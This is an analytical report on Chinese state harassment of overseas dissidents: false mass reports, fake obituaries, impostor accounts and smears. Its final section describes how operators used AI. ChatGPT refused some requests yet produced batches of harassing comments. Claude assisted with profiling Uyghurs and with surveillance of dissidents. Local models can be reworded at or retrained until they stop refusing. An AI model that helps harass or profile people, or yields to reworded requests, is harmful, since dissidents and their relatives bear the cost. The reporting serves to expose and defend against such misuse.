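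Comparing the wording, origins and timing of reports would have exposed the Zoom complaints, but similarities can also have innocent explanations. Campaign groups give supporters a text to copy, people in the same office share an internet connection, and a shocking video can attract thousands of honest reports in an hour. Similarities are a good reason for a platform to look more closely at a set of reports, but not to discard it automatically.

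### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some protection against false reports. Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to offer a free internal appeal for at least six months after a decision. Users can appeal removals, reduced visibility and suspensions, whether the platform judged the content illegal or against its own rules. The platform must reverse a mistaken decision without undue delay, and it cannot leave the appeal entirely to software.

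Article 23 requires a platform, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing notices and appeals from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. In deciding whether someone has done so, the platform must consider how many they sent, what share were unfounded, how serious the misuse was and, if possible, what they intended.

Article 20 would help someone in Hui's position more than Article 23 would. The notices Article 23 covers are claims that content is illegal, but the operators allegedly accused Hui of violating X's standards. Article 23 also focuses on people who complain frequently, so a campaign that spreads its reports across many fake accounts may escape it. If a provoked reply was abusive, a complaint about it is not manifestly unfounded. An appeal under Article 20 at least lets the account holder explain the provocation to a person.

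These rights depend on where the user is. A dissident in Italy can use them against X, but one in California generally cannot. They also apply only after the platform has acted.

### The cost of ignoring reports

Giving reports less weight is the simplest defence against mass reporting, but it also hurts people who need help quickly, including dissidents. If operators fill X with copies of Hui's account, his supporters will probably organise to report them. The supporters' reports will arrive together and use similar words, much like the operators' reports.

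In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), a survey about how platforms should handle reports, 20 respondents stressed that platforms must prevent abuse of the system. Some wanted platforms to verify that every report came from a human without a political agenda. Respondents also wanted platforms to hide the identity of people who report, in case the accused retaliate. These wishes are hard to reconcile because a platform that checks the people who report has to collect more information about them and then protect it.

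| Safeguard | Benefit to critics | Cost to real victims |
|---|---|---|
| Count copied reports as one | Numbers alone achieve less | Friends who use the same text count once |
| Require human review before a penalty | A reviewer can notice provocation or staging | Abuse stays online longer |
| Give new accounts less weight | Newly made fake accounts achieve less | New users wait longer for help |
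| Verify who is reporting | Fake accounts are easier to find | People who fear retaliation may stay silent |

Platforms could reduce the conflict by letting the number of reports influence how soon they review a post, but not whether they punish its author. A real victim would still get attention quickly, and a critic would lose an account only if a reviewer found a violation. This is probably the best general approach, though a hostile group could still use up reviewers' time. A platform can review a thousand reports about one post together, but if the reports are spread across several hundred replies, as they may have been in Hui's case, someone has to read each reply, which delays other reviews.

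As with court orders, a platform can hide urgent material such as a home address first and check afterwards. Rudeness in a political argument is rarely so urgent, so a platform can read the whole exchange before it restricts anyone. That would have given Hui a chance to show who started it.

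## False death notices and copied accounts

The user also described operators who lied about critics or impersonated them instead of mass-reporting their real accounts. They falsely announced that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, and they copied Hui Bo's account.

### The "death" of Jie Lijian

According to the user, operators made a fake obituary for Jie and photos of a gravestone, then posted them online in large numbers. OpenAI does not say whether the user gave a date for this, but its investigators found that someone had done much the same thing in 2023.

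In July of that year someone opened an X account whose name translates as "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee". In China a funeral committee formally arranges a prominent person's funeral, so the name made the account look like a proper source for news of Jie's death. The account tweeted an obituary on 24 August. Voice of America's Chinese service reported in October that claims of Jie's death had also spread on the Chinese internet in August. OpenAI quotes the report's description of "mass-produced and widely reposted messages" with fake obituaries, memorial photographs, mourning halls and gravestones. The X account last posted in April 2024.

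The mourning halls were presumably online memorial pages. These are familiar in China, where the government has encouraged people to mourn online instead of burning paper money for the dead, according to RADII's *Chinese Woman Learns Online That She’s Been Dead for Over a Decade*. A reader who came across one for Jie would not have found the format odd.

Somebody clearly planned this hoax, because a person who had only believed a rumour of the man's death would not have made a picture of a gravestone for him. The X account had also existed for at least 24 days before it tweeted the obituary, which suggests preparation. However, X lets people rename their accounts, so the owner may have opened it for something else.

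The planner is much harder to identify. OpenAI states that it cannot directly attribute the X account to any specific operation. The user's description fits the posts, but Voice of America had already published the same details. A fact only the hoaxers could have known, such as who made the gravestone picture, would be far better evidence, but OpenAI does not report one.

The timing does not help much either. Meta announced its removal of the Spamouflage network on 29 August, five days after the obituary. Sarah Cook, writing for Freedom House, called such revelations "just the tip of the iceberg" of Beijing's disinformation. Meta can remove accounts only from its own platforms, so whether an account survived on X does not show whether it belonged to the network.

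Dissidents have good reason to suspect Beijing of such attacks, but they can be wrong. In December 2024 Michigan Public carried an NPR investigation of one dissident's story that Communist Party agents had phoned in bomb threats to China's embassy in Bangkok and several hotels. The agents had supposedly given a family's name so that Thai police would arrest the family. The only documents supporting the story were two emails that seemed to come from the Dutch immigration service, and Dutch officials told NPR that both were forgeries. Su Yutong, an activist and freelance reporter, had at first blamed the Chinese government for bomb threats against her. Michigan Public reported that she was no longer sure after reading NPR's findings.

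A rival activist or a nationalist volunteer could have started the rumour about Jie. But the amount of material makes a lone prankster less likely, and the user described having access to a unit with the staff and motive to do it. It is more likely than not that operators took part, but that judgement depends more on the user's general reliability than on the posts.

### Threats, mistakes and smears

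Unlike a death threat, which works by frightening its target, a false death notice can do harm even if the target never sees it, because other people may believe it. It can also feel like a threat to a target who does see it, as a photograph of a gravestone bearing one's own name may well do.

Death threats can also be fake. In July 2026 a purported "Beijing hit list" of prominent Tibetans circulated on social media in English, Tibetan and Chinese. Phayul's *Viral 'Beijing hit list' targeting prominent Tibetans likely ‘fake’* (2026) cast doubt on its authenticity. The list's author might be a Chinese official, an enemy of Beijing or someone seeking attention, but in any of these cases it can frighten the people named on it.

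Some people invent deaths for money. Vera Files' *The scheme behind scams* (2018) describes websites in the Philippines that falsely reported celebrities' deaths to attract visitors. Former president Fidel Ramos and former first lady Imelda Marcos had each been falsely reported dead at least twice in two years. This business depends on famous names, so it is unlikely to explain a long effort to make people believe a Chinese dissident is dead.

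| | Effect on the target | Effect on relatives | Effect on followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False death notice | Has to prove that he or she is alive | May grieve, or suspect murder | May stop looking for new posts |
| Death threat | May hide or stop speaking | May fear for their own safety | May rally round or keep away |
| Honest error | Can usually get a correction | Grieve until they learn the truth | Often see the correction |
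| Smear | Has to answer a shameful charge | May share the shame | May lose trust and leave |

A Chinese exile can answer a false death notice by posting a video, but China blocks X, so a relative who reads the rumour on a Chinese website may never see the denial. The relative could telephone, but contact with a dissident abroad can attract the police. Repeated hoaxes also make a true report less believable. If operators had already falsely announced a dissident's death and the dissident then disappeared, friends might lose days assuming it was another hoax.

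OpenAI does not report how Jie's relatives or followers reacted.

### Why a false report of death may not be libel

A libel suit over a fake obituary may fail, because a New York appeals court held in 1912 that a plain false report of someone's death is not libellous in itself.

*The New York Times* listed a man named Cohen, of St. Marks Avenue in Brooklyn, under the heading "Died". Cohen sued for $10,000, claiming the notice had exposed him to scorn and ridicule and caused him mental suffering. The newspaper answered that death happens to everyone and is no disgrace.

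In *Cohen v. New York Times Co*, the trial judge, Crane (1911), let the case go ahead. He reasoned that a false story can be libellous if it makes a person ridiculous, even if it implies no fault. New York courts had already accepted claims from a professor whose poverty a newspaper had mocked and from a bride whose groom had supposedly failed to appear, though neither story suggested that its subject had done wrong.

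On appeal, Jenks (1912), in *Cohen v. New York Times Co*, took a narrower view of what libel protects. He accepted that the notice might annoy Cohen and get him teased. But he wrote that libel is an injury to reputation, and people do not think worse of a man for dying, since everyone dies and nobody can help it. "Prematurity is the sole peculiarity" of such a report. He thought the earlier cases were different because the newspapers had told sensational stories about their subjects.

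This reasoning is persuasive for a line in a newspaper's death column. It is less persuasive for a campaign like the one against Jie, partly because a fake obituary can include much more than the fact of death. Jenks distinguished Cohen's case from one in which a newspaper had falsely reported that a dentist died by suicide. Jie's obituary could likewise be libellous if it gave a shameful cause of death, but OpenAI does not translate the text.

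Malice may also matter. In *McBride v. Ellis*, an older South Carolina case, someone allegedly sent a newspaper an obituary of a living woman that greatly exaggerated her age, giving it as 95. The court found malice and allowed her claim. Jenks declined to follow *McBride*, but *McBride* is closer to Jie's case than Cohen's is, and a court outside New York could prefer it.

In a dispute over a tabloid report that the publicist Chen Sam had cancer, New York courts reasoned much as Jenks had. An appeals court ruled in January 1996 that even a false report of cancer is not automatically libellous, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *False report of cancer not automatically libelous* (1996). New York's highest court later agreed that the story was not defamatory. It said cancer was "neither contagious nor attributed in any way to socially repugnant conduct", the Reporters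 Committee reported, and that the diagnosis did not imply Sam was unable to serve her clients.

A person in Jie's position could try other claims:

| Claim | What the target must show | Fit with a fake obituary |
|---|---|---|
| Libel | Damage to reputation | Poor, unless the notice adds something shameful |
| False light | A highly offensive false picture of the person, published knowingly or recklessly | Possible, but some states reject the claim |
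| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Outrageous conduct and severe distress | Probably the best |
| Injurious falsehood | A malicious lie that cost the person money | Good, if there was a financial loss |

The claim for emotional distress fits best because it concerns suffering, which Jenks thought libel could not redress on its own. The target still has to overcome *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), in which the US Supreme Court threw out a preacher's award over a crude parody because no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact. The Court held that public figures can win such claims over a publication only if it contains a false statement of fact and the publisher knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Someone who forges an obituary knows it is false and wants readers to take it as fact.

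In *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967), the US Supreme Court held that New York's privacy law could not be used to punish false reports on newsworthy matters without the same kind of proof. A forger's conduct would easily meet that test, but the law covers only the use of a name or picture for advertising or trade, so it is poorly suited to a political hoax.

*Ratcliffe v. Evans* (1892) is an English precedent for injurious falsehood. A newspaper had falsely reported that an engineer's firm no longer existed. The report did not insult him, but he lost customers and won damages. A dissident who lives on donations or paid speeches could make a similar argument if supporters stopped paying because they thought he was dead.

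All these claims need a defendant, and nobody has publicly identified the people who announced Jie's death. A target can sometimes sue the website instead. RADII describes a woman in South China who sued an online memorial platform after finding her own obituary there. The obituary said she had died tragically more than ten years earlier. In the United States, Section 230 would usually protect a platform from such a suit if somebody else had posted the notice.

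### Copies of Hui Bo

The user claimed that operators had created dozens of lookalike accounts on X so that people searching for Hui Bo would find the fakes. When OpenAI's investigators searched for his name in November 2025, the top results included many accounts with his name and picture, but none was his real account.

Lookalike accounts do not have to be convincing to work. If a search returns one real account and 24 copies, and nothing distinguishes them, a person choosing at random has a 4 per cent chance of finding the real one. Hui's account did have a blue checkmark, but that helps only people who scroll far enough to see it. Making many copies also protects the operators, because the rest remain if a platform deletes one.

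Some of the copies listed an email address and phone number that were not on Hui's own profile. OpenAI suggests that this may have been further harassment. If the details were really his, strangers could use them to pester him. If they belonged to the operators, the operators would have received messages meant for Hui. Adding the operators' contact details to copies of Teacher Li's account would be especially dangerous, because people in China who sent footage there could be giving the police evidence against themselves. OpenAI does not report that this happened.

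Su told Congress that fake sex advertisements had drawn men to her home, according to Michigan Public.

### Getting to Bluesky first

The user described a different aim on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, where operators created accounts in the names of leading dissidents before the dissidents could join.

OpenAI found five Bluesky accounts that appeared to impersonate Hui, all created on 5 December 2024. It also found smaller batches of accounts that copied Teacher Li and Cai Xia, a former professor at the Communist Party's Central Party School and a frequent target of Spamouflage. Many users were leaving X for Bluesky in the weeks after the US election that November, so an official who expected Chinese critics to move too would have had reason to create the accounts then.

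Impersonating a dissident is easier on a platform the dissident has not joined. On X, a careful reader can compare a copy with the original. Where there is no original, a reader who finds five accounts may assume that one is genuine. If the dissident joins later, the real account is the newest and has the fewest followers, which are normally signs of a fake.

Five accounts impersonating one man, all opened on the same day, almost certainly came from one person or group. A swindler who copies celebrities to sell bad investments would have little reason to choose these three critics. Although it is unclear who opened the Bluesky accounts, they are better evidence of the user's inside knowledge than the posts about Jie. OpenAI found the accounts through its own search and cites no earlier news report from which the user could have learned of them.

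Dissidents can counter this tactic by announcing any new account on their existing one, and by saying which platforms they have not joined. On Bluesky, a person who owns a website can use its address as a username, which an impostor cannot copy exactly. Platforms can look for accounts that share a name and a photograph, especially those created on the same day. A person needs to check the results, because many Chinese people have the same name and some copies are open parodies or fan pages.

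### The exposure website and the Wang Dan smear

Operators also exposed dissidents' private information on a "pro-Japan exhibition hall" website, called revealscum, to put psychological pressure on them. In China, where memories of the Japanese invasion remain strong, calling someone "pro-Japan" can amount to calling them a traitor, so the label added an insult to what may have been accurate personal details. If the details were accurate, a denial or a libel suit would have done little to help.

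The smear against Wang Dan built on an earlier accusation of sexual abuse against him. According to the user, operators then invented claims that tied Wang and two other dissidents to the scandal. OpenAI found matching material on blogs, Reddit, YouTube, Tumblr and Behance, a site where designers show their work. The material apparently began around mid-2023, always named the same three people together, and often used homophobic and pornographic language.

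The repeated use of the same three names made the material easy to trace, as the odd hashtag did in the campaign against Takaichi. Building on an existing accusation also made the lies harder to answer, because a reader who looked up the scandal would find that the accusation had really been made. OpenAI does not say whether it was true, and the later inventions are not evidence either way. Libel law fits the two dissidents whom operators added to the story far better than it fits Jie, since a false link to a sex scandal plainly damages a reputation.

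## Whether the tactics silence people

Operators can silence a critic in four ways. They can make the critic stop speaking, get a platform to remove the critic's account, keep the audience from finding the critic, or make the audience stop believing the critic. They use each tactic mainly for one or two of these purposes.

| Outcome | Tactics that aim at it | What success would look like |
|---|---|---|
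| The critic stops speaking | Fake immigration officers, pressure on relatives, publishing private details | Fewer posts, or none |
| The platform removes the account | Forged court documents, mass reporting | A suspended account or a deleted post |
| The audience cannot find the critic | Lookalike accounts, mass reporting that leads to a restriction | Searches that return only copies |
| The audience no longer believes the critic | Sexual smears, accusations of spying | Followers who leave or ignore new posts |

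The false death notice is harder to classify. It did not discredit Jie Lijian, but a follower who thought he was dead had no reason to look for him, so its effect is closest to that of the lookalike accounts.

Removing a critic's account doesn't always silence the critic. According to *China*, a statement by the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, the Chinese platform Weibo shut down Teacher Li's account at least 52 times before removing him altogether. He switched to X in April 2022 and found a far larger audience there, although people in China generally need special software to get past the state's blocks and read him. Critics can also be silenced while their accounts stay open, if they are too frightened to post.

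### Few people saw the posts

In one update, the user recorded that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3 per cent, drew more than 300 shares or comments. The posts against Sanae Takaichi that OpenAI found fell far short of that threshold. The tweets typically got no response, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views.

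Even the figure of 150 may overstate the operation's success, because people who control thousands of accounts can supply 300 comments themselves. The unit also averaged only about 250 posts per platform. Spreading posts this way let it list many platforms in a status report, but it is a poor way to build an audience on any of them.

On 30 November 2025 the X accounts of Teacher Li, Hui Bo and the pro-Taiwan user @xu96175836 were still active, so any attempt to remove them had failed or not lasted. This is weaker evidence about outcomes other than removal, since Hui's account was restricted and copies of it filled the search results.

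These three may also be unusual. Operators have little reason to keep harassing someone who has gone quiet, so recent status reports probably overrepresent people who have kept speaking out.

### The user's claims of success

The evidence that the campaign had a strong effect comes almost entirely from the user. The status reports mentioned dissidents who had lost followers, posted less or given up because of the harassment. In some prompts, the user also claimed that platforms had taken down dissidents' accounts. OpenAI writes that these claims "should not be taken lightly", but it does not say how many people gave up or who they were.

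The user had a reason to exaggerate, and even an honest official could be wrong about why a critic went quiet. Critics also stop posting because they are tired, have found a demanding job or have quarrelled with other activists. If an operator harasses several hundred people for a year, some of them would have gone quiet anyway. Finding out how many the harassment silenced would require comparing them with similar critics who were not harassed, and OpenAI does not describe any such comparison in the user's reports.

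### Reach or capacity

Researchers often judge influence operations by how many people see or share the material. OpenAI does this with the Breakout Scale, which rates operations from 1 to 6. OpenAI put the Russian network Rybar at the top end of Category 3 because its posts spread among several communities on several platforms. In June 2026 it put a Chinese campaign about tariffs and technology in Category 1 because the posts stayed on one platform and drew little response. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) used a similar test when it reported that the campaigns OpenAI exposed that month did not appear to have been effective. OpenAI did not rate the cyber special operations.

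Reach is a useful measure because outsiders can count views, compare operations and check officials' claims of success. Without it, any government programme with a large staff can look dangerous, and alarmed publicity can give a failed campaign the attention it could not get by itself. Judged by reach, several hundred operators whose posts almost nobody reads are mostly wasting Chinese public money.

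Sasha Baker, writing in OpenAI's newsletter, answered that people who still measure China's operations by likes and retweets are "missing the point". She proposed judging this case by "institutional capacity" instead. She meant that the user's files described a permanent part of the security services, with provincial teams and hundreds of staff. Ben Nimmo similarly told reporters that the repression was "industrialized", according to Lyngaas.

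The best argument for Baker's view is that a permanent unit can keep trying. If a platform rejects one forged document, the unit can send another next month. A Chinese unit could also quickly reach many more people by winning over one popular influencer, without writing any better. OpenAI found that a ChatGPT user linked to Rybar had generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and it traced six of them to different X accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. The difference in followers probably explains most of the gap in views.

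But capacity reflects a government's effort, and a well-staffed unit can fail for years, as Spamouflage did. Baker's measure is much more useful for judging what the operators might do next than for judging whether they have already silenced anyone.

The useful evidence of whether a threat silenced someone is what that person did next, not how many people saw the threat. Only one dissident received the warning from the supposed immigration officials. If the dissident believed it and stopped speaking, it succeeded completely. If the dissident had instead exposed it in a post that a million people read, it would have failed. A hostile reply can likewise hurt its target even if nobody else reads it.

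Reach is still a fair measure for the hashtags against Takaichi, the sexual smears and the false obituary, because they needed an audience. But views are only a rough guide even for these, since a rumour of Jie's death that reached ten people would matter a great deal if they were his relatives.

Chinese police guidance also suggests that officers care about more than reaching a large audience. ICIJ, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, examined a leaked 84-slide presentation from 2013 by the public security bureau of Tekes County, in Xinjiang. It set out 18 methods for controlling "key individuals" whom the police considered a threat. Officers could put pressure on relatives, reduce a person's income (which the presentation called "cutting off oxygen"), create mistrust among activists or look for immoral behaviour. Most of these methods can work without a public audience.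 The presentation came from one county and is over a decade old, but ICIJ found that people abroad described similar treatment.

### What the harassment did to Teacher Li

Teacher Li's case is the best documented test of whether pressure works. *Li Ying. L'altoparlante* (Yuan, 2026), a New York Times profile published in Italian, reports that police visited his parents whenever he posted. The Chinese embassy in Italy accused him of fraud in a letter to the Milan language school where he taught, and he lost his job. His Chinese bank accounts were frozen, and he moved four times in a year. At his most isolated, he stayed indoors for two weeks and lived almost entirely on McDonald's deliveries.

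In October 2024, Li's security camera showed two men outside his flat in Turin. Li had planned to broadcast live if anyone came to seize him, but when one of the men reached into a pocket, Li froze and forgot. The man took out a can of spray paint and wrote the Italian word for "rape" on the door. By the next morning Li had moved out. He believes the Chinese government hired the men, but the Italian police have not published any findings.

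The attack seems to have made him more active. He began travelling to human rights conferences and meeting diplomats and politicians in Europe, Asia and North America. He told Yuan that when you can look the abyss in the eye, the abyss slowly begins to fear you. He had also kept going as the online abuse grew. In August 2025 he gave Asahi Shimbun GLOBE+ an interview under his real name, published in Japanese as *二度と中国には帰れない…インフルエンサー李老師が実名で語る「続ける覚悟」* (2025). The title begins "I can never return to China" and mentions his resolve to continue.

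His audience also grew, from 1.9 million followers on X in 2025, according to ICIJ, to 2.2 million in June 2026, according to Yuan. It grew even though Chinese police had begun in 2024 to summon his followers and press them to unfollow him. Some presumably did, so the total might have grown faster without the pressure. Yuan reports that the account drew more than six billion views a year between 2023 and 2025.

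It is less clear whether operators have made him harder to find. ARTICLE 19 accused X of shadow banning his account, which means making it less visible without telling him. The organization blamed Chinese pressure because little else seemed to explain it. That is weak evidence, since a platform's ranking software can also demote an account by mistake, and mass reporting could have the same effect without any pressure on X's management.

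Follower counts don't measure whether people trust Li less, because a reader who has begun to doubt him may still follow him. Berggruen Institute's *virtual civil society is coming to china* quotes Li as saying that "the point of my work is to build trust" and that even dissidents mistrust one another. Smears and lookalike accounts could therefore damage his work even while his audience grows.

Li's supporters responded to OpenAI's February findings in the unsigned *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in which they denied that the attackers were "an ordinary hacker group or spontaneous online mob". But Li is a poor guide to how most dissidents respond, because a beginner with 200 followers and no contacts among journalists or diplomats has less protection and less reason to continue.

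The pressure on Li also affects the people who send him material from China. Laura Harth of Safeguard Defenders told Yuan that Li is like a loudspeaker for them. If he stopped, many of them would lose their audience, although no operator had ever threatened them.

### What 105 targets told reporters

For the investigation *China Targets*, ICIJ and its partners interviewed 105 people in 23 countries whom Chinese authorities had targeted. They included Chinese and Hong Kong dissidents, Uyghurs and Tibetans. Reporters compared their accounts with police documents, secretly recorded interrogations, and calls and messages between 11 security officers in China and nine targets overseas.

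| What people reported | Number | Share of the 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment of relatives in China or Hong Kong | About half | About 50% |
| A belief that someone had followed or spied on them | 60 | 57% |
| An online smear campaign | 27 | 26% |
| Physical threats or assault by civilian party supporters | 22 | 21% |
| Suspicious messages or attempted hacking | 19 | 18% |

Harassment of relatives was about twice as common as online smears, so a study of social media alone would miss much of the pressure. But ICIJ did not take a random sample, so these shares do not apply to Chinese people abroad in general. Some answers also record what people believed, and someone under stress can easily mistake a stranger for a spy. The Chinese embassy in Washington called allegations of transnational repression "groundless".

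ICIJ does not say how many of the 105 stopped speaking out, but some of the interviews describe how pressure can change what activists do. Jiang Shengda, an artist in Paris, leads a small group of Chinese activists. His mother called from Beijing as he prepared to speak at a protest during Xi Jinping's visit in May 2024. He guessed that the police were making her call, did not answer, and gave his speech. Jiang said that the police had used the same methods on the families of other members, and that some members had given up activism and left.

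In March 2025, while Jiang was making a documentary about Teacher Li, officers told Jiang's father that his son should stop working with Li. So operators can isolate a prominent critic by frightening the people who help him, even if he keeps posting.

Carmen Lau, a former Hong Kong district councillor living in Britain, kept campaigning after the Hong Kong authorities offered about $130,000 for her capture. She now wears a mask in public, sees fewer people and has lost contact with her family in Hong Kong. She told ICIJ that a counter-terrorism officer in London advised her to avoid protests and reduce her online activity. The advice may have been sensible, but following it would have given the Hong Kong authorities much of what they wanted.

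Emile Dirks, who researches authoritarianism at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told ICIJ that Xi tolerates no opposition to Communist Party control over China and the diaspora, "however small or weak". If Dirks is right, even critics with few followers can become targets.

Schenkkan (2025), in *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression*, argues that authoritarian governments are targeting exiles in more places than ever. CIVICUS's *Transnational repression* (2026) reports that more states than ever are doing so, with China still in the lead. This spread suggests that governments think these methods work, or at least that they lose little by using them, but it does not show that most targets give in.

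### The people who are hard to count

Studies of targets probably miss many people whom harassment has silenced. Someone who has closed an account and stopped answering messages is harder for a reporter to find than an activist who speaks at rallies, and may refuse an interview.

This can distort the results badly. For example, if operators harassed 100 critics and 60 stopped speaking, a reporter might manage to interview 32 of the 40 who carried on but only six of the 60 who stopped. About 16 per cent of the interviewees (six of 38) would have stopped speaking, compared with 60 per cent of all the critics harassed.

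Other biases work in the opposite direction. People who suffered serious harassment may be more willing to talk to a reporter than people who ignored a few insults, which would make the typical campaign look harsher than it is. Someone who left politics for several reasons may also remember the threats most clearly.

Most of the people ICIJ interviewed had not reported state-backed threats to the authorities where they lived, some because they feared retaliation and others because they did not expect the police to help. Official figures would therefore miss many of the people threatened, including many who were willing to talk to ICIJ.

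A better study would start with a list of critics drawn up before the harassment began and track how often they posted, what they posted about and whether they still attended protests. It would compare them with similar critics whom operators had not targeted. Researchers would have to protect the list, because it would be valuable to the police. They would also need to ask critics why their behavior had changed, since someone who posts less may have moved to a private group.

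Even that study would miss people who never spoke publicly. Yuan writes that most Chinese people who move abroad because they are fed up with censorship are too afraid of retaliation to speak out. A threat against one well-known dissident may discourage many of them, if they hear about it. This could be the campaign's largest effect, but researchers can't detect it by looking for deleted accounts or drops in posting.

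## What AI contributed

ChatGPT's known part in the campaign was clerical work, polishing the user's status reports. It refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. The other AI work the user described involved different models. No source connects AI to the impersonation of US immigration officials or the forged county court documents. The impersonators may have needed only to act convincingly, and the forgers could have used ordinary office software.

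| Work | AI involved | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Editing status reports | ChatGPT | OpenAI saw the prompts |
| Planning the campaign against Takaichi | ChatGPT refused | OpenAI saw the prompts |
| Monitoring, profiling, translation, content and internal paperwork | Mostly Chinese models on local machines | The user's claim |
| Cartoons of Takaichi on Pixiv | Unidentified | AI labels on four of one account's five cartoons |
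| "Screenshots" sent with false reports | Unidentified | The user's suggestion |
| Jie Lijian's death notice and the copies of Hui Bo's account | None reported | No source mentions AI |
| Posing as US immigration officials | None reported | No source mentions AI |
| Forging US county court documents | None reported | No source mentions AI |

AI could have helped with either American episode, but the existence of a tool is not evidence that these operators used it. In a separate case in the February report, someone, probably in China, asked ChatGPT how to install face-swapping software, and the model answered from the program's public documentation, according to CyberScoop. The "False Witness" scammers used ChatGPT to make fake bar association cards. OpenAI does not link either group to the user.

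### The models the user named

According to one of the user's monthly reports, teams in the province had tried three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI could not confirm this, and even if the teams did try the models, they may not have used them routinely.

| Model | Maker and release | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | Reason through a problem in writing, summarise, translate and draft |
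| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba, September 2024 | Similar language work, in sizes that suit anything from a laptop to a server |
| YOLOv8 | Ultralytics, January 2023 | Find and label objects in pictures and video |

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 are Chinese language models. Either could list the friends, employer and city mentioned in a critic's posts and draft hostile replies in English. YOLOv8, an object-detection model that is not Chinese, can mark every person in footage of a protest or learn to spot a particular banner, but it can't identify the people without separate face-recognition software.

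None of the three models generates images, so the cartoons and the fake screenshots probably came from something else. The user's list may also be out of date, since an office that was trying these models in 2025 could download much better ones today.

### Why nobody sees a local model at work

ChatGPT prompts go to OpenAI's computers, so the company can examine suspicious ones and close the account. It can also train the model to refuse certain requests. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine, so its maker receives no prompts and has no account to close. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but operators can reword them as often as they like without anyone noticing, or retrain the model until it stops refusing. If the maker later improves the safeguards, copies already downloaded don't change.

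American models can be used this way too. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes users, probably in China, who promoted a tool for finding online calls to protest about human rights in China and passing them to the Chinese authorities. One account used ChatGPT to debug code that seemed designed to run the tool. The model that appeared most often in the code was Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. OpenAI knew about the tool only because its developers wanted help from ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not see whether anyone had used the code.

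Banning a user can achieve little once such a system is running. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a consultant who used the company's model, Claude, to design a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards and runs entirely on local models. Anthropic closed the consultant's account, which ended Claude's role in the design but did not affect the platform.

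Local models still require hardware and people to maintain them, and they may write less well than the best commercial services. That could explain why the official in the February case, whose colleagues had Chinese models, used ChatGPT for their paperwork, a choice that exposed the campaign. OpenAI has said it can't tell why two later Chinese operations chose ChatGPT.

### Did AI make the campaign possible?

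ECNL's *How AI is powering transnational repression* (2026), a study by a European group that works on civil society law, finds that AI has "dramatically escalated" the sophistication and scale of transnational repression. Tech Policy Press' piece of the same title calls AI systems "a core engine" of digital repression. In February, however, CyberScoop wrote that most of the groups in OpenAI's report used AI in limited ways to amplify existing operations.

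To say that AI made this particular campaign possible, one would have to accept three premises:

1. Operators used AI for the tactics.
2. They could not have carried out those tactics without it.
3. AI, rather than staff, gave the campaign its size.

There is reasonable evidence that operators used AI somewhere in the campaign, but very little that they used it for impersonation, forgery, mass reporting or false identities. The only direct evidence of these uses is one remark by the user suggesting that AI-made screenshots accompanied some of the false reports.

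The tactics did not depend on AI. The fabricated complaints against the Tiananmen commemorations on Zoom date from June 2020, about two and a half years before ChatGPT existed. The false notice of Jie's death spread in August 2023, more than a year before either language model the user named was released. Image generators were available by then, so somebody may have used one for the gravestone, but a photo editor would have been enough.

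The user claimed that the campaign had 300 operators in one province, which suggests that the work still needed many people, so the campaign's size is not evidence of AI's contribution. OpenAI also concluded from the cases in its February report that AI-generated content was not the decisive factor in how many people a post reached.

A more defensible claim is that AI makes the same tactics faster, though how much faster depends on which step takes the most time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator needs nine minutes to write a false complaint and one minute to file it, or six complaints an hour. If AI cuts the writing time to almost nothing, the operator can file nearly 60. But if writing takes one minute and setting up a believable account takes nine, cutting the writing time raises the total from six to fewer than seven.

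AI can also remove clues. A language model could have worded each of the Zoom complaints differently and corrected their shared spelling mistakes. It would have helped the court forgers much less, because a platform can look up the case number on even a flawless forgery. Operators with access to AI also don't always use it well. The first hashtag against Takaichi was in awkward Japanese, although good translation software was easy to find by October 2025.

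### Insults for Teacher Li

The two groups of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI described on 10 June 2026 mainly wrote about American technology policy, but both also pursued dissidents.

The operators of the first group probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. They asked OpenAI's models for public information about Teacher Li and for short insults to direct at his team's X account. OpenAI says its models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. The operators also tried to harass other Chinese commentators, including Lu Yiheng and Xu Chi.

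The second group had more success, using ChatGPT to produce large batches of short comments in Chinese, some meant to harass dissidents. OpenAI does not explain why its models wrote these comments after refusing to insult Li. The requests may have been milder or better disguised. Nothing connects either group's operators to the February user, though the second group's prompts used vocabulary typical of the Chinese police.

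### Claude and the choice of targets

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes accounts linked to Chinese municipal police and state security offices. A cyber police unit used Claude to help run a system that tracked politically sensitive incidents daily and watched accounts including Teacher Li's on X. A state security bureau asked for the starting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

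Another operator, whom Anthropic believes with low confidence to be a contractor for Chinese state security, used Claude to analyse messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups. The operator wanted to find Uyghurs in Syria, and people with access to them, who might be open to recruitment because of money trouble or separation from their families. The operator also singled out people with relatives in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese police could pressure. The operator planned a mass-reporting campaign against Uyghur journalists abroad, but Anthropic does not report that anyone carried it out.

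This kind of profiling may matter more to dissidents than faked documents do. Pressure on relatives was the most common form of harassment among the people ICIJ interviewed, and it works only if officers know who the relatives are. Matching names across thousands of messages used to take a team that could read the language.

Anthropic also writes that a Chinese religious affairs unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. That is the best evidence that AI can replace staff in this work, but the detailed case study makes a weaker claim. It describes one operator doing the work of a team and doesn't mention the earlier teams.

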